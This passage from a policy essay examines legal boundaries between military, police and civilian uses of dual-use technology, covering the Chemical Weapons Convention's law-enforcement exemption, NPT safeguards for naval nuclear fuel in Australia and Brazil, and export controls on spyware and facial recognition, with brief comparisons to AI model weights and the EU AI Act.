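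The broader reading rests on the word "including", which implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control and so might require other chemicals. One reply is that the limit on types and quantities still applies, and that a chemical likely to kill some of the people police want to arrest or rescue is the wrong type. The duty to declare stocks also favours the narrower reading. Each member must tell the OPCW which chemicals it holds for riot control, but need not declare those it holds for other police uses. It would be odd if negotiators had required governments to disclose tear gas while letting them keep something more dangerous secret.

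The ICRC's summary also challenged the idea of a separate class of "incapacitating" chemicals, because experts could find no scientific line between these and lethal agents. Some anaesthetics considered for police use are as toxic as some chemical warfare agents. The debate was therefore about whether police could use poisons as deadly as those the treaty had banned for armies. Defenders of expanding bullets for police could argue that a pistol round does less damage than a military rifle bullet, but there was no comparable argument for these chemicals.

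Other governments had shown interest. Crowley reports that China possessed such weapons for use against individuals and that Israel had reportedly used one. Scientists in the Czech Republic, India, Iran, the United Kingdom and the United States had done potentially relevant research since 1997. British and American officials later declared that their countries neither had nor were developing such weapons.

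### The decision of December 2021

The Convention's members held their first five-yearly review conference in spring 2003, about six months after the siege, but did not take up the question. Doctors and aid organisations continued to raise it. The British Medical Association concluded in 2007 that no existing agent could incapacitate people in such an operation without a risk of death, and that one was unlikely to appear soon. Germany and Switzerland declared in 2013 that their police could use only riot control agents. In December 2015 Australia circulated a paper, with 21 co-sponsors, that asked every member to state its position.

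The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, provided the technical basis for a decision. Its 2018 report found that chemicals acting on the central nervous system do not qualify as riot control agents, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation. Drugs that are safe in an operating theatre can have a very low safety margin when released as an aerosol, a cloud of fine particles or droplets. This is because an aerosol spreads unevenly through a room, people react differently to the same dose, and a weapon must work fast. The board noted that police use of such chemicals had already caused deaths and permanent harm.

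The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) records the members' decision, by vote on 1 December 2021, that this use is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Munitions designed to harm people by releasing such an aerosol are therefore chemical weapons, which members must declare and destroy. The decision rests on the existing treaty text, including the limit on types and quantities. Members also told the scientific advisers to keep reviewing the subject, because the understanding depends on the current state of science.

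Fifty-two members co-sponsored the decision (OPCW, 2021). The vote was 85 to 10, with China, Iran and Russia among those against (Crowley and Dando, *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, 2024). The OPCW has 193 members, so fewer than half voted in favour.

#### The objection that the conference exceeded its powers

Two days before the vote, China, Iran, Russia and Syria rejected the decision. They called it "an ultra vires act", meaning one beyond the conference's legal powers, and said it could not affect members' rights and obligations.

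That March, Russia had argued in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021), a paper for the OPCW's Executive Council, that the decision would create new duties. It said that members could create these only by amending the treaty, which each government would then have to ratify, and that an "understanding" of an existing treaty needs consensus. Russia also objected that nobody had defined the banned chemicals or "law enforcement", that tear gas is itself usually an aerosol, and that the ban could harm medicine and industry.

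The complaint about industry is weak, since the decision covers only law enforcement and does not affect other permitted purposes. The complaint about definitions is fair, and Crowley and Dando share part of it. The dispute over the conference's powers is harder to resolve. The Convention lets the conference decide "any questions, matters or issues" related to the treaty, and Crowley and Dando see the vote as a clarification of existing rules. But treaty law gives special weight to an interpretation only when the parties agree on it. In a 2014 case about whaling, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions as an agreed interpretation when some parties, notably Japan, had not supported them. Russia therefore has a reasonable argument that the vote alone does not bind it.

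That would not make the Moscow gas lawful. Russia remains bound by the Convention, and the narrower reading of "law enforcement" may have been correct from the start. Russia's statements on the point are hard to reconcile. In 2018 it told other members that the Convention does not regulate police use of these aerosols. In the 2021 paper it criticised Western research into incapacitating weapons as contrary to the Convention, arguing that these chemicals fall under the definition of chemical weapons, and praised Germany and Switzerland for limiting their police to riot control agents.

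#### The gaps that remain

Crowley and Dando welcome the decision as a significant advance but identify several gaps. The decision bans police use of chemicals "acting on the central nervous system" without defining that phrase or listing examples. It does not cover chemicals that act on other parts of the body or that police deliver in a form other than an aerosol. The passage on munitions covers only devices "specifically designed" to cause harm, so general-purpose equipment may fall outside it. The OPCW also has no dedicated process for implementing the decision.

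They recommend an indicative list of covered chemicals, a scientific working group, and further guidance that would extend the ban to every form of delivery and to other vital bodily functions. They also want governments to stop researching, making and stockpiling such weapons, as well as using them.

Most of these gaps exist because the members limited their decision to one kind of chemical and one form of delivery. The Convention's own definition has neither limit, so a government that wanted to close the gaps could argue from the treaty directly. The danger is that another government will claim that whatever the decision omits is allowed.

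### Tear gas on the front line in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine have used a chemical meant for police, the reverse of the Moscow case, where police used a chemical that resembled a weapon of war. The OPCW (2024) reported that laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples Ukraine had collected after a gas grenade fell on border guards' positions near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. The OPCW (2025) reported in February that grenades from dugouts at an observation post also contained CS, and its June report on a third visit confirmed CS again.

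None of these visits established who had dropped the grenades. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, OPCW staff told members that their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from".

Ukraine then investigated the Illinka incident with help from the OPCW. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) summarises an Associated Press story, according to which this was the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military. The evidence includes footage from a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, and soldiers needed medical care after 3,000 of them.

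Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy dismissed the 79-page report as resting on a fabricated post from a defunct channel. The OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, which supports the integrity of the samples more than the finding about who dropped the grenade. That finding comes from Ukraine, a party to the war, but it is plausible, and Meduza reported in May 2023 that a Kremlin-backed news channel had described Russian forces using tear gas grenades on Ukrainian troops.

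On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop and asked the OPCW to help identify the perpetrators. According to Western intelligence cited in the Reuters story *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026), Russian forces used the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches so that they could shoot them. The ban on tear gas in war exists largely to prevent this tactic.

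There is no gap in the law here. Article I prohibits dropping tear gas on trenches, Russia is a party, and customary law forbids it too. The failure is in enforcement, which is harder because police are allowed to use tear gas. Governments may lawfully make and store tear gas grenades, so a grenade in a depot is not evidence of a violation until someone uses it in war.

The limit on types and quantities could have helped earlier, at least with larger munitions. Crowley wrote in 2016 that Russian companies had reportedly developed tear gas mortar shells, rocket-propelled grenades and 500-kilogram cluster bombs. These are as unsuited to policing as the Turkish mortar round, but the OPCW had no procedure for deciding which delivery systems break the treaty. Governments had also let smaller breaches pass. Nobody publicly challenged the US at the OPCW over reports that its forces had used riot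 control agents to clear caves in Afghanistan, or Turkey over reports that its forces had used them against Kurdish fighters.

Between 2009 and 2013, human rights monitors reported violations involving riot control agents in at least 95 countries or territories. Crowley thinks some police also breached the limit on quantities by using so much gas in confined spaces. No member publicly raised such a case at the OPCW either.

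### What the exemption cost and what it bought

Defenders of the police exemption usually argue that there might have been no treaty without it. This is convincing for tear gas, because police almost everywhere relied on it, one government could have blocked consensus in Geneva, and the Senate's condition shows how closely American support depended on the issue. The resulting treaty has 193 members, which had destroyed more than 98% of declared stockpiles under inspection by the time of the 2021 vote. By comparison, the exemption's worst known result is one operation that might have happened without it.

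The defence is weaker for the undefined phrase "law enforcement". A clause limited to riot control agents would have given police the permission they needed to use tear gas, and Germany and Switzerland accepted that limit without apparent difficulty. A special provision could have covered lethal injection. Some government might have refused even this, but the Senate's condition concerned the military use of tear gas and is no evidence that stronger police chemicals were essential to the bargain.

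The Convention's voting rules also explain less of the long delay than they seem to. If consensus fails, a decision needs only a two-thirds majority of those voting, so Russia could not have vetoed one in 2005 or 2010. Thirteen years passed before a group of governments formally asked the others for their positions, and the vote came six years later. During those thirteen years, governments that might have wanted such weapons had little reason to raise the subject, and no second siege made it urgent for the others. The treaty did not make members return to the phrase "law enforcement". Its negotiators could have required members to define it by the first review conference, which would have kept the compromise of 1992 and put the question on the agenda six months after the deaths in Moscow.

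## Can a gap be left open safely? Nuclear fuel for submarines

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not require Russia to disclose, before the Moscow siege, what gas its police might use. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, also has a gap, since it allows states to exclude nuclear fuel for military submarines from inspections. But a state that wants to use this exclusion must first notify the inspectors and negotiate terms with them. No state did so for about fifty years, and Australia and Brazil are now the first to try.

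### Where inspection stops

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure what enters and leaves each site. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of material early enough to respond. For weapons-grade uranium, the IAEA sets that amount at 25 kilograms.

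The treaty bans nuclear explosives and requires inspection of material in "peaceful nuclear activities". A submarine reactor is military but not an explosive, so a state without nuclear weapons may have one and can withdraw its fuel from inspection. Yet some submarine reactors run on uranium that could be used directly in a bomb.

Paragraph 14 of the standard inspection agreement, a 1972 IAEA document known as INFCIRC/153, sets out how a state withdraws material for such a use:

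1. The state informs the IAEA of the activity. It must make clear that it will not use the material for explosives, and that the activity breaks no earlier promise to use the material only peacefully.
2. The state and the IAEA agree an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. While the material is outside safeguards, the state keeps the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition, and of any exports.
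4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA's consent covers only timing, procedure and reporting. The paragraph gives the agency no power to approve or reject the military activity and no right to classified information about it. It also requires the agency to agree "as promptly as possible". Inspectors would therefore know how much uranium a navy had declared, but without further measures they could not check that it was still in the submarine.

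The paragraph also doesn't define when the military activity begins. If it begins when uranium leaves the enrichment plant, inspectors can no longer track loose material in the fuel factory, whereas they can count every piece of finished fuel if it begins when the fuel enters the reactor. Much of the protection depends on details like this, which each state has to negotiate.

### Australia

In September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a defence partnership under which Australia will acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. The first are due from the United States in the early 2030s, and the first built in Australia is due in the early 2040s. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, estimates that each American submarine carries about 2,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, 80 times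 the IAEA's threshold. Other published estimates are nearer 500 kilograms, or 20 times the threshold.

The fuel will be hard to reach. Australia will receive the reactors as complete, welded units with enough fuel for the submarine's whole life, about 33 years, so its navy will never need to open them. To get at the uranium, a future government would have to cut through the hull and put the submarine out of service. Once the reactor had run, the fuel would be dangerously radioactive. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel.

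Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, doesn't want the agency to rely on the design and the promises alone. The proposed checks start in the supplier's factory, where inspectors would measure the fuel before anyone seals the reactor, then photograph and mark the unit. During the submarine's service, they would check tamper-proof seals on the reactor compartment in port at least once a year and use radiation monitors at naval bases. At the end, they would match the unit to its original records before it went back to the supplier or into storage under inspection. Checks only at the beginning and end would not be enough, because an inspector who found fuel missing after 33 years would be decades too late. This makes the seals the most important measure, but they also require the most cooperation from the navy. Rauf puts a question mark against several of the in-service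 measures.

The negotiations are in their fifth year. *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report on Australia by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, listed basic points still under discussion: advance notice, checks on the fuel before it enters the arrangement, how long the arrangement lasts, and when normal inspection resumes. In November 2025 the partners told the IAEA's Board of Governors that they were also discussing how to design new facilities so that inspectors can check them easily (Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*). *Agenda item 11*, a statement from the mission in June 2026, reported further talks in Australia in March but no finished arrangement, and there was still none in September 2026.

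The notice has nevertheless brought inspectors in well before any fuel arrives. In May 2023 they visited the planned construction site and the naval base that will maintain the submarines. They have since studied satellite images and collected environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. Australia also has a strong reason to finish the talks. The AUKUS agreement on naval propulsion, in force since January 2025, allows the United Kingdom and the United States to transfer nuclear material only once the arrangement with the IAEA is in place, as the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna noted that year.

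### Brazil

Brazil's navy has worked for decades on a submarine with a Brazilian reactor and fuel, and expects to launch it in the 2030s. The fuel will contain less than 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so it could not be used directly in a weapon. The greater risk is that Brazil's enrichment plants could in principle enrich the uranium further. Australia's submarine fuel, by contrast, is suitable for a bomb, but the country has no plants to process it.

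Brazil's inspection agreement also includes Argentina and ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency. Its Article 13 corresponds to paragraph 14 but refers to "special procedures". It expressly covers submarines and prototypes, so the procedures can also apply to the test reactor Brazil is building on land.

Brazil notified the IAEA in December 2021 and proposed procedures in May 2022. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a separate report on Brazil, the agency responded in late 2022 with its own outline, designed to verify the fuel without revealing sensitive technology. In September 2024 Brazil supplied updated design information for the test reactor, and inspectors tried out a procedure there for checking its construction while protecting secrets. Talks were still under way in November 2025, when Australia welcomed the cooperation in *Agenda item 5(e): Naval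 Nuclear Propulsion*, from its Permanent Mission in Vienna. In February 2026 Rauf described Brazil's talks as reportedly further along than Australia's, but added that other member states still had no clear picture of the procedures.

A sealed unit would not work for Brazil, because its reactor will need new fuel every seven to ten years, or sooner. Rauf proposes that inspectors attend each refuelling, count the fuel elements by serial number and reseal the compartment. They would check the seals at least every three months while the submarine was in Brazilian waters, and monitor the enrichment plants continuously.

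Australia has accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights to look for undeclared sites, but Brazil has not. This matters because a state that diverted submarine fuel would need somewhere to process it, and finding that site may be easier than watching a submarine at sea.

### Dangerous precedent or known exception

China is the loudest critic of the AUKUS plan. In a communication that the IAEA circulated in 2025, it objected that nuclear-weapon states would transfer large amounts of weapons-grade uranium, outside safeguards, to a state without nuclear weapons. China is a military rival of the AUKUS partners and has nuclear submarines of its own, so its motives are open to question. But Rauf, who has studied naval fuel since 1987, calls the exclusion a "loophole" and expects the first arrangements to shape later ones. Grossi warned in October 2021 that the plan could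 set a precedent, according to the Pacific news service PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021).

The fear is that a government could announce a submarine programme as cover, enrich uranium to a high level for it, withdraw the uranium from inspection and make a bomb. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it had decided to build naval reactors. Paragraph 14 applies equally to trusted and distrusted governments, so if Australia obtained loose terms, the agency would find it hard to refuse them to Iran.

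The AUKUS partners reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the exclusion is part of the inspection system. *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), a speech published by the British foreign ministry, adds that the NPT permits transfers of uranium at any level of enrichment if they are not for weapons and meet the relevant safeguards duties. The partners also promise that throughout each submarine's life the IAEA will still be able to confirm that nobody has diverted declared material or misused declared sites, and that Australia has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

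The partners have the better legal argument. Paragraph 14 does not limit where the material comes from or how enriched it is, so a transfer can be unprecedented and still comply. But the critics have a point about the risk, because no state has yet withdrawn fuel under the paragraph and brought it back. Fifty years without abuse is weak evidence of safety when so few states could have used the exclusion. Outside the five recognised nuclear powers, only India had a nuclear submarine when Brazil opened its talks, as the International Business Times noted, and India never joined the NPT.

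South Korea is now the third country with such plans. In October 2025 President Trump approved its plans for nuclear-powered submarines. The country's navy chief has said they would use uranium enriched to 20% or less, and its defence minister expects the United States to supply the fuel. In 2004 the IAEA reported that South Korean scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring it. As of February 2026, Rauf saw no evidence that South Korea had formally told the agency about the submarines. The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reported that by November Grossi was welcoming the country's commitment to its non-proliferation duties. South Korean governments had been interested in such submarines long before AUKUS, so the timing does not show that Australia's example caused the plan. But the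 terms Australia obtains will soon matter to South Korea too.

#### Who should negotiate

Both sides accept that the IAEA should verify the fuel by negotiated means, but they disagree about who should set the terms. Rauf wants member states to agree general procedures in advance and the Board to authorise them, with confidential details for each country settled afterwards. The AUKUS partners want each state to negotiate privately with the IAEA's staff. They argue that involving other governments would politicise technical work and that a "one size fits all" model would fail because the programmes differ so much. The differences between the Australian and Brazilian reactors support the second argument, but a common minimum would still be possible, such as measuring all fuel before it leaves inspection.

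Private talks also make the result harder to judge. The partners accept that Grossi will send the finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action", but it is unclear from that phrase whether the Board must approve the arrangement or may only take note of it. The NPT's members are unlikely to write a common rule soon. Their 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, mainly because of a dispute over Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

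### What notice and negotiation add

Paragraph 14 keeps the two regimes separate and sets a procedure for material that moves between them. A single rule requiring inspection of all nuclear material, including submarine fuel, would close the gap on paper, but the main nuclear navies would almost certainly refuse to open their reactors. If the rule bound only states without nuclear weapons, it would widen an inequality that many of them already resent.

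The procedure makes this boundary safer than the one in the EU AI Act. The Act's change-of-use rule brings a military system back under the law when police borrow it, but nobody has to report the change. A state that withdraws submarine fuel must announce it beforehand, while inspectors can still measure what is leaving. The announcement also starts a negotiation in which the inspectors can ask for more than the text alone provides, as they have in Australia.

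How much the inspectors obtain depends on their bargaining position. Australia cannot get its fuel without an arrangement, so a slow negotiation delays delivery. Brazil makes its own fuel, which no foreign supplier can withhold, so the only pressure on it to agree comes from its legal duties and its reputation. A drafter who copied the nuclear model would therefore want to bar the supplier from delivering until the negotiation ended. Nobody will know for decades how well the arrangements work, because no submarine fuel has yet left inspection under either country's arrangement.

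### Where the comparison with software fails

If a dishonest government skipped the notice and took 25 kilograms of uranium from a civilian store, inspectors could find out because the accounts would no longer balance. This makes the duty to notify enforceable, and software has no equivalent. Copying an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, leaves the original in place, so an auditor would find the civilian copy whether or not an army had another.

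The rest of the nuclear procedure depends on the same physical facts. A seal shows whether someone has opened a reactor, but a model file can be copied without visible damage, and access logs help only if the person copying it does not control them. Submarine fuel eventually comes out and goes back under inspection, whereas an army can return a model or promise to delete it, and no inspector could rule out that it kept a copy. AI regulators also have no measure like the 25-kilogram threshold, which is based on how much material a bomb needs.

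Software can also cross the boundary far more often than submarine fuel. A submarine reactor crosses it perhaps twice in 33 years, so several years of talks are tolerable. Police can borrow an army's face-recognition software for an evening and return it the next day, and no regulator could negotiate each exchange. A workable notice for software would have to cover a whole programme or contract, and come from someone who can see when the software crosses the boundary. A company that runs a model on its own servers knows when a defence ministry opens an account, what it agreed to and whether it asked for different safeguards. The company loses that view once it delivers the weights to a classified network. Inspectors similarly lose sight of the fuel when a submarine leaves port, but they can wait for the submarine to return.

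## Do export controls restrain use at home? Spyware and facial recognition

Governments require a licence to export some software, including surveillance tools sold to foreign police and intelligence services. A licensing officer may refuse a sale because the buyer is likely to use the tool for repression. Export law does not require this assessment when the officer's own government buys the tool.

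### A border crossing as the trigger

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which governs exports of dual-use items from every EU member state, applies when an item leaves the EU's customs territory. Emailing software to a customer outside the EU, or making it available to them online, also counts as an export. A company in Munich that makes equipment for intercepting phone calls therefore needs a licence to sell it to the police in Cairo, but not to the police in Bavaria, and normally not to the police in Warsaw.

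The regulation's legal basis explains this. EU legislators adopted it under Article 207 of the treaty, which gives the EU power over foreign trade. A recital calls the common controls a prerequisite for the free movement of dual-use items inside the EU, so the regulation exists partly to make checks between member states unnecessary.

The EU's export law does not cover imports either. When a European intelligence service buys Pegasus, the phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, the Israeli defence ministry has to license the sale.

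Israel's export controls can restrain police in the countries they exclude, but not Israel's own police. In November 2021 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the Defense Ministry had cut the number of countries to which companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. Israel's police had a version of Pegasus, and the courts and a 1979 wiretapping law governed their use of it. An official review in 2022 found no evidence that they had hacked phones without a court order, but found that the software had collected more data than the law allowed.

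### The surveillance tools added in 2013

In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two kinds of surveillance tool to their list of controlled dual-use exports. Reporters had found European surveillance equipment in the hands of governments that fell during the Arab Spring, including a French internet-monitoring system in Libya.

The first entry concerns "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences to extract data or change how the device works. Negotiators controlled the systems that create, deliver and command such software. They left out the software itself, because controlling it might have meant that a person travelling abroad with an infected phone needed a licence. The second entry concerns systems that monitor internet traffic across a large network, extract the content and search it for particular people. It excludes systems designed for marketing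 or managing network quality.

The entry on intrusion software alarmed security researchers, who use similar tools to find and report flaws. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, their protests led American officials to renegotiate the wording. In 2017, Wassenaar members added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The American rule did not take effect until 2022.

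SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counts five categories of surveillance tool that the EU has added to its own export control list since 2013. SIPRI calls all of them single-use technologies, meaning they are made specifically for police and intelligence agencies. States have refused to list tools that also have ordinary civilian uses, because they fear disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. Police therefore buy many tools that no list covers.

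### The EU's catch-all control

Article 5 of the 2021 regulation contains a catch-all control for unlisted tools. It applies to "cyber-surveillance items", meaning dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring or extracting data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that an unlisted item of this kind may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such an intention through its own checks must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

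The EU's 2024 guidelines define three terms in ways that narrow the control. "Specially designed" means designed mainly for covert surveillance. Surveillance is "covert" if the person watched could not objectively expect it. An exporter is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse. A company that merely suspects misuse therefore has no duty under the EU rule, although a member state may impose one in national law.

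Face recognition fits this definition badly. According to the guidelines, software for analysing stored video could fall within it. But SIPRI points out that many of the most worrying systems use cameras that everyone can see, and people who walk past them can arguably expect to be watched. On that reading, a system that identifies every passer-by in a city centre might escape the control because its cameras are not hidden.

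According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, of which 233 were for telecommunications interception systems. They granted 293 authorisations and issued 13 denials, down from 20 in 2023. The denial rate of about 4% is hard to interpret because companies may not apply for sales they expect officials to refuse. SIPRI found in 2024 that governments and exporters had made little use of the catch-all, probably because exporters were unsure how to apply it.

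Human Rights Watch was more critical in 2026. It documented exports of interception systems and intrusion software from EU countries, including Bulgaria and Poland, to Azerbaijan, Rwanda, Serbia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network. Human Rights Watch also objected that the EU publishes technology types and destination countries separately, so outsiders cannot work out who bought what, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission "attaches great importance" to the subject. The European Commission (2026) has since begun an overall evaluation of the regulation.

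### Spyware in the United States

The US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, after finding that the company had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against journalists, activists and officials. The listing came with a "presumption of denial" (Techdirt, *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist*, 2021), so officials will normally refuse licence applications to send American technology to NSO.

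The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a listed company but does not forbid anyone to buy from it. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that a contractor for the US government had signed a contract for an NSO phone-location tool on 8 November 2021, five days after the government announced NSO's listing. The FBI later acknowledged that the contractor had been working for the bureau, said it had not known the tool came from NSO, and ended the contract.

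An executive order President Biden signed in March 2023 bars federal agencies from making operational use of commercial spyware if they determine that it poses a significant security risk to the US government or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. The order restricts use at home, but only narrowly, because its tests concern foreign spies and foreign abuses. Spyware from a vendor with careful foreign customers could pass both tests, even if an American agency then used it too freely against people in the United States. The order leaves that risk to be limited by warrant requirements and the Constitution.

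In September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay about $2 million to Paragon, an Israeli company whose Graphite spyware can read encrypted messages on a phone. Within weeks, the Department of Homeland Security paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order. During the pause, an American private equity firm bought Paragon. The Trump administration lifted the pause at the end of August 2025.

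In July 2026 Gary Peters, the ranking member of the Senate homeland security committee, demanded that ICE explain its purchase of the spyware Graphite, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*. Shaw (2026), in *Sen Peters Demands Answers on ICE's $2 Million Graphite Purchase*, reports that Peters also asked whether the agency had used Graphite inside the country. Peters sits on the committee that oversees ICE's parent department, so the fact that he had to ask shows how little is publicly known about domestic use.

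The purchase is part of a larger programme. Neal (2026), in *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech*, found in federal procurement records that ICE has set aside $96 million over five years for tools that extract data from phones, made by Cellebrite, another Israeli company. Its previous contract with Cellebrite, from 2019, was worth $35.5 million. YAC News, a small human rights site, reports in *ICE seeks 1,500 intelligence analysts for AI surveillance and biometric tracking* (2026) that the agency also wants contract analysts for AI and biometric watchlists.

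The 2023 order delayed the Paragon contract for about eleven months, which no export rule could have done. But the order leaves the decision to the agencies, so an agency under a new president could make the opposite judgement about the same company.

Courts have also constrained NSO. WhatsApp sued the company under American anti-hacking law after NSO's spyware reached about 1,400 WhatsApp users' devices. In October 2025 a judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users and cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The order protects users regardless of which country NSO's customer is in, but it binds only NSO and covers only WhatsApp.

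### Spyware inside the European Union

The European Parliament opened an inquiry in 2022 into member states' own use of Pegasus and similar spyware. NSO told the committee that it had sold to 22 agencies in 14 EU countries. In June 2023 the Parliament condemned abuses in Poland and Hungary, and asked Greece and Cyprus to withdraw export licences that did not comply with the dual-use regulation. It recommended conditions that any member state should meet before using spyware, such as approval by a judge and a limited list of crimes.

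The Parliament's recommendations are not binding. SIPRI reported in October 2024 that the Commission was drafting a response on misuse at national level, and urged the Parliament to press for a common approach to the purchase and use of these tools as well as their export. The EU has passed one binding rule, but it covers only journalists. Under the European Media Freedom Act, whose spyware provisions have applied since August 2025, governments may put spyware on a journalist's device only when investigating serious crimes, and normally only after a judge or another independent authority approves it.

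A case in Italy shows why campaigners had wanted more. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 users, including journalists and activists, that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. The Italian government confirmed that its intelligence services were Paragon customers. A parliamentary committee concluded that the services had lawfully monitored several activists who helped migrants, but found no evidence that they had targeted one of the journalists WhatsApp had warned. Paragon ended its Italian contracts, a sanction that EU law did not provide for.

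Poland took the slower route of criminal law. Prosecutors said in 2024 that the previous government's agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people. In December 2026 they charged nine people, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO itself had access to the eavesdropping, according to Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*. NSO has rejected such claims for years. The charges support the view that general law covers domestic use, but they became possible only after voters replaced the government that bought the spyware.

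### Facial recognition: listed abroad, unevenly governed at home

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police and other public security bodies, and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. American firms need a licence to send controlled parts or software to any of the 28.

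In the listing, the US government condemned the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance of a minority, but it had no general rule on the technology at home. In 2018, Congress had barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment, but out of concern about Chinese espionage. Agencies could still buy the same capability from an American supplier.

No federal statute specifically regulates police face searches. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019. Washington state requires a warrant for continuous or real-time tracking in most cases, and Maine allows searches only for listed purposes, through the state police or the FBI. Virginia imposed a near-ban in 2021 and relaxed it a year later. In many other states, police departments write their own rules. In 2021, the Government Accountability Office surveyed 42 federal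 agencies that employ law enforcement officers about their use of facial recognition. Twenty used it, and most of those that relied on outside systems did not know which systems their staff were using.

The strictest state privacy law, in Illinois, does not cover the police. It requires companies to get consent before they collect a person's face data, but it exempts contractors working for state and local government. When Clearview AI settled a lawsuit under that law in 2022, it agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide, but police outside Illinois could remain customers.

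The contrast is less hypocritical than it looks, because police in Xinjiang could detain people without trial based on the software's results, while an American defendant has a lawyer and can ask a court to exclude evidence. The separate rules for police bullets have a similar justification, but they rest on a stricter standard for opening fire, and there is no comparable national standard for face searches. SIPRI notes that in July 2024 officials proposed adding facial recognition tools to the US export control list. The change would have required exporters to get a licence for a product that a sheriff could buy without one.

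### A European ban that stops at the EU's edge

The EU has the reverse gap. The AI Act forbids companies to place on the market, put into service or use in the EU certain AI systems, such as those that score people's social behaviour in harmful ways, infer employees' emotions at work, or build face databases by indiscriminate scraping. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a system in the EU, so a European company that develops a workplace emotion reader and sells it only in Asia does not break the ban by making that sale.

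The European Parliament tried to change this. Its negotiating text of June 2023 would have extended the Act to EU-based providers that sold prohibited systems outside the EU, but the final Act does not include the clause. When the negotiations ended that December, Amnesty International accused lawmakers of a double standard for letting European firms profit abroad from systems the EU considers too harmful for its own residents. Amnesty had reported in 2020 that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold surveillance technology to Chinese public bodies, including facial recognition for the Shanghai police.

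The dual-use regulation covers only part of the gap because its surveillance controls apply to tools for covert monitoring. Software that reads employees' emotions with their knowledge isn't covert, and a government's social scoring system may involve no surveillance tool at all. A database of scraped faces is more likely to be covered, since people do not expect a photograph on social media to end up in a police search. Even then, the licence requirement depends on evidence that the buyer intends repression or serious rights violations, whereas the AI Act bans the practice whatever the buyer intends.

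Defenders of the final text can argue that the EU should not decide what other countries allow, and that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese or American suppliers. The first argument has some force for workplace software in a democracy with its own labour law. It is weaker for social scoring, which the EU banned as a violation of human dignity, a value it does not consider exclusively European. The second argument could be made against any export control, and the EU controls exports of interception systems despite it.

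### Clearview and the foreign police client

Data protection law can reach further than either regime because it may apply based on where the people in the data are. The British case against Clearview tests whether a company falls outside that law by serving foreign governments.

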